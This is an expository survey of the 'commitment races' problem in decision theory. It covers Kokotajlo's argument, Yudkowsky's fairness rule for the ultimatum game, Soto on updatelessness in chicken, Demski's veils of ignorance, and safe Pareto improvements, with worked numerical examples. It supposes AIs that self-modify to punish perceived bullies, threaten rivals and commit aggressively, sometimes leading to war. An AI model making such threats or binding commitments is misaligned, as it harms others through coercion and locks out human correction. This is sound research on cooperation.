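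Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes the general danger. It considers consequentialists, by which it means agents that choose only by the expected results of their actions and ignore how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, whoever commits first can largely control what the other does, so each wants to commit as early as possible. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once.

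Even commitments that seem fair can conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other instead uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet years later, they go to war.

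To see how the two standards can conflict, suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Alice values every dollar, but Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so it gives them $50 each. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives Alice $66.67 and Bob $33.33, which is two-thirds of the most each could gain. If Alice has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and Bob to Nash, each thinks the other is a bully, and they get nothing because their demands add up to $116.67.

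An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early makes them commit before they are wise enough to foresee the problem. They would all gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains individually by committing before the others. He adds that he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

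### Can an agent make bullying unprofitable?

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races arise only among agents that respond foolishly to commitments. He considers the ultimatum game, in which two players get $10 to share only if they agree on how to split it. If the other player demands $6 when he thinks $5 is fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and so gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share, however early they committed to it.

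The same rule would make the dispute over the $100 less destructive. If Alice demands $66.67 and Bob thinks she deserves $50, he agrees just under three-quarters of the time. They then lose the whole sum to an honest disagreement about fairness about a quarter of the time, which is wasteful but much better than outright conflict.

Kokotajlo agreed that sophisticated agents might handle such cases well, and said he was worried about agents that follow standard decision theory. Dai was less sure that a solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer to one game into a decision theory, even informally. He suggested that agents may just have to race as cleverly as they can, with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky then said he didn't know how to resolve a basic structural problem, and had only been describing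 properties a solution should have.

Another participant pointed out that an aggressive agent needn't be stupid. It may have committed because doing so looked advantageous at the time, and it may refuse to reconsider for fear of losing bargaining power. Yudkowsky's rule removes the gain from bullying, but that deters only agents that consider how others will respond before they commit. The rule still leads to damaging fights with agents that don't.

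*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), proposed that an agent shouldn't simulate its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The post now claims only that its method may prevent disaster when both sides race and their demands overlap slightly.

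### Using information without being controlled by it

Soto's 2024 post on updatelessness gives a more general argument. In the game of chicken, it seems sensible to find out what the other driver will do and go straight only if that driver will swerve. A driver with this strategy never crashes. But a timid opponent who learns of the strategy will go straight, knowing that the driver will give way. An agent that lets its action depend on its opponent's action gives the opponent some control over what it does. If it ignores the opponent's action, it keeps its bargaining power but may crash.

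An agent can't keep this bargaining power just by not looking at the other car, because it also learns about its opponent by guessing what they will do or thinking about their incentives. It may therefore commit before thinking further, in case it discovers something that would make it back down. Soto imagines a frightened agent that thinks about commitment races for three seconds and then commits to being aggressive, with little idea of what it might have missed.

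An agent's prior can trap it in a bad policy. Suppose Alice commits to going straight because she thinks only 5% of other drivers have done the same. If the real figure is 60%, her policy is worth −5.6 on average, while waiting would be worth −0.6. More evidence could correct her estimate, but she has committed not to let evidence about other drivers change what she does. She needs that commitment because if she waited on learning that many drivers had committed to going straight, other drivers would have a reason to commit too.

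Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent never needs to stay ignorant, except when another agent punishes it for having learned something, though he thought the punisher would have to lose by punishing it. Soto added in reply that agents with different priors will let different information affect their actions, so their policies may clash. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would have priors that let them coordinate.

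Greater intelligence may not solve this. Soto distinguishes tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, from tasks that get harder as the agent improves, such as beating a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing a copy, because smarter agents are better at finding agreements but also better at tricking each other out of a larger share. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that superintelligent agents would mostly settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily without commitment races.

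This doesn't show that updateless agents would take over. Committing to be aggressive is a risky bet that turns out well if others give way and badly if they don't. Agents that update may survive longer because they avoid the worst outcomes, or they may lose most of their resources to aggressive agents. Soto didn't know which effect would be stronger.

### Rules under which no information is harmful

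A commenter in the same thread thought we could design agents that never regret learning something. Such an agent would think about its opponents as much as it liked and treat them in a way that gave them a reason to think about it too. In chicken, it would first propose a fair lottery to decide who swerves. If it found that its opponent had committed to going straight, it would still go straight often enough to make the opponent regret not joining the lottery.

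With the payoffs above, the lottery is worth 0 to each driver. If Alice goes straight with probability r against an opponent who always goes straight, the opponent averages 1 − 11r, so the commitment is unprofitable once r is above 1/11, or about 9%. At r = 1/11, Alice averages about −1.82 against this opponent, which is 0.82 less than the −1 she would get by always swerving.

The commenter also described a version for programs that can read each other. Each program first looks for a joint plan that both Alice and Bob consider fair. If the programs don't find one, Alice's program limits Bob to what he would get under the plan she considers fair, minus a small penalty, and does as well as it can for Alice within that limit. Bob then gains by moving towards her idea of fairness, and his program gives her the same kind of incentive.

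Soto replied that if information can never harm an agent, that agent would never gain by binding itself. Soto was fairly sure that only a completely updateless agent has this property. Such an agent is stuck with its prior. Soto also asked why Alice would want to go straight after learning that Bob will, unless she values fairness for its own sake. If she wants to influence Bob's choice of program, he might in turn punish any idea of fairness that isn't close to his own. Finally, looking for a joint plan requires each agent to think about the other, which a commitment race discourages.

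Soto thought agreement was possible. Agents that begin with enough confidence in one another will do their part, and others may judge it safe to think about a joint plan. The commenter asked whether every prior might lead to optimal behaviour given enough observations. Soto said it certainly wouldn't, and the commenter had already mentioned priors that move further from the truth with each observation. The proposed rules could work well among agents with compatible ideas of fairness, but they don't explain how agents would come to have such ideas.

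### Different veils of ignorance

Demski traces the problem to the way a UDT agent coordinates with itself. It chooses a policy from behind a veil of ignorance, before it knows which case it is in, and all its possible selves then follow that policy. This works because those selves share a prior, but separate agents may not share one. People often have similar beliefs because they have spent a long time learning about the same world, but the veil removes what they have learned. Each agent then has to construct its own veil and can't see the others'.

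Demski suggested that agents might instead learn to behave as if they were updateless. Their veils could then reflect what they know about the world and might be similar enough for them to cooperate. He wasn't sure this would help.

His later proposal, *Geometric UDT* (2025), develops open-minded updatelessness by using Nash bargaining between the hypotheses in one agent's prior. It measures each hypothesis's gain against what that hypothesis would get if the agent simply updated. Two agents with different priors would still have to reach an agreement.

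A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (March 2026) makes a similar distinction. Acausal trade is cooperation between parties that can't communicate or affect each other, where each acts on what it expects the other to do. The post argues that acausal trade is less strange than it sounds, since ordinary trades also rely on uncertain information about the other side. Commenters objected that a party has no reason to do its share unless the other's behaviour depends on whether it actually does so. Others added that there could be far too many possible partners, all wanting different things, for an agent to model any of them well.

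The commenter says that an agent is already mostly coordinated with itself across times and possible situations, and that updateless policy selection is the best way to exploit this. But it doesn't create coordination among agents that had never considered one another. To coordinate, those agents have to start listening to a shared computation, which the commenter compares to a contract. For example, two drivers might sign a contract under which a program decides who swerves. Signing is a kind of updating, because each driver lets a new calculation influence their policy. Once they have signed, the program can be updateless and choose one policy for everyone who listens to it.

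The commenter calls this a sketch. Signatories should choose a contract based on their values, without knowing exactly what it will require of them. Its terms can depend on who signs. A driver who expects to win by refusing still has to be persuaded to sign, and drivers may race to propose contracts that favour them.

### Making clashes less costly

Agents could try to reduce the damage from incompatible commitments instead of preventing them. One proposed protocol imposes a delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and its decision can depend on what the others decide. This could prevent some clashes, but it creates new races.

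DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for research on another approach. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that all of them are better off, whatever strategies they started with. It doesn't require them to agree on what is fair, and it needn't shift bargaining power from one agent to another.

In chicken, for example, the drivers might agree to replace any real crash with a simulated one in which each loses 3 instead of 10. But if they took the smaller loss into account when choosing their policies, they would become more aggressive. By the earlier calculation, committing would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the other driver had committed was below one third, instead of one tenth. The agreement is safe only if both drivers keep choosing policies as if they would lose 10 in a crash.

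Agents also have to accept the agreement before it can help them. DiGiovanni warns that AIs, or the people overseeing them, might first lock in commitments that are incompatible with it, or weaken the other side's incentive to agree. An agent that rushes to commit could do this without having heard of safe Pareto improvements.
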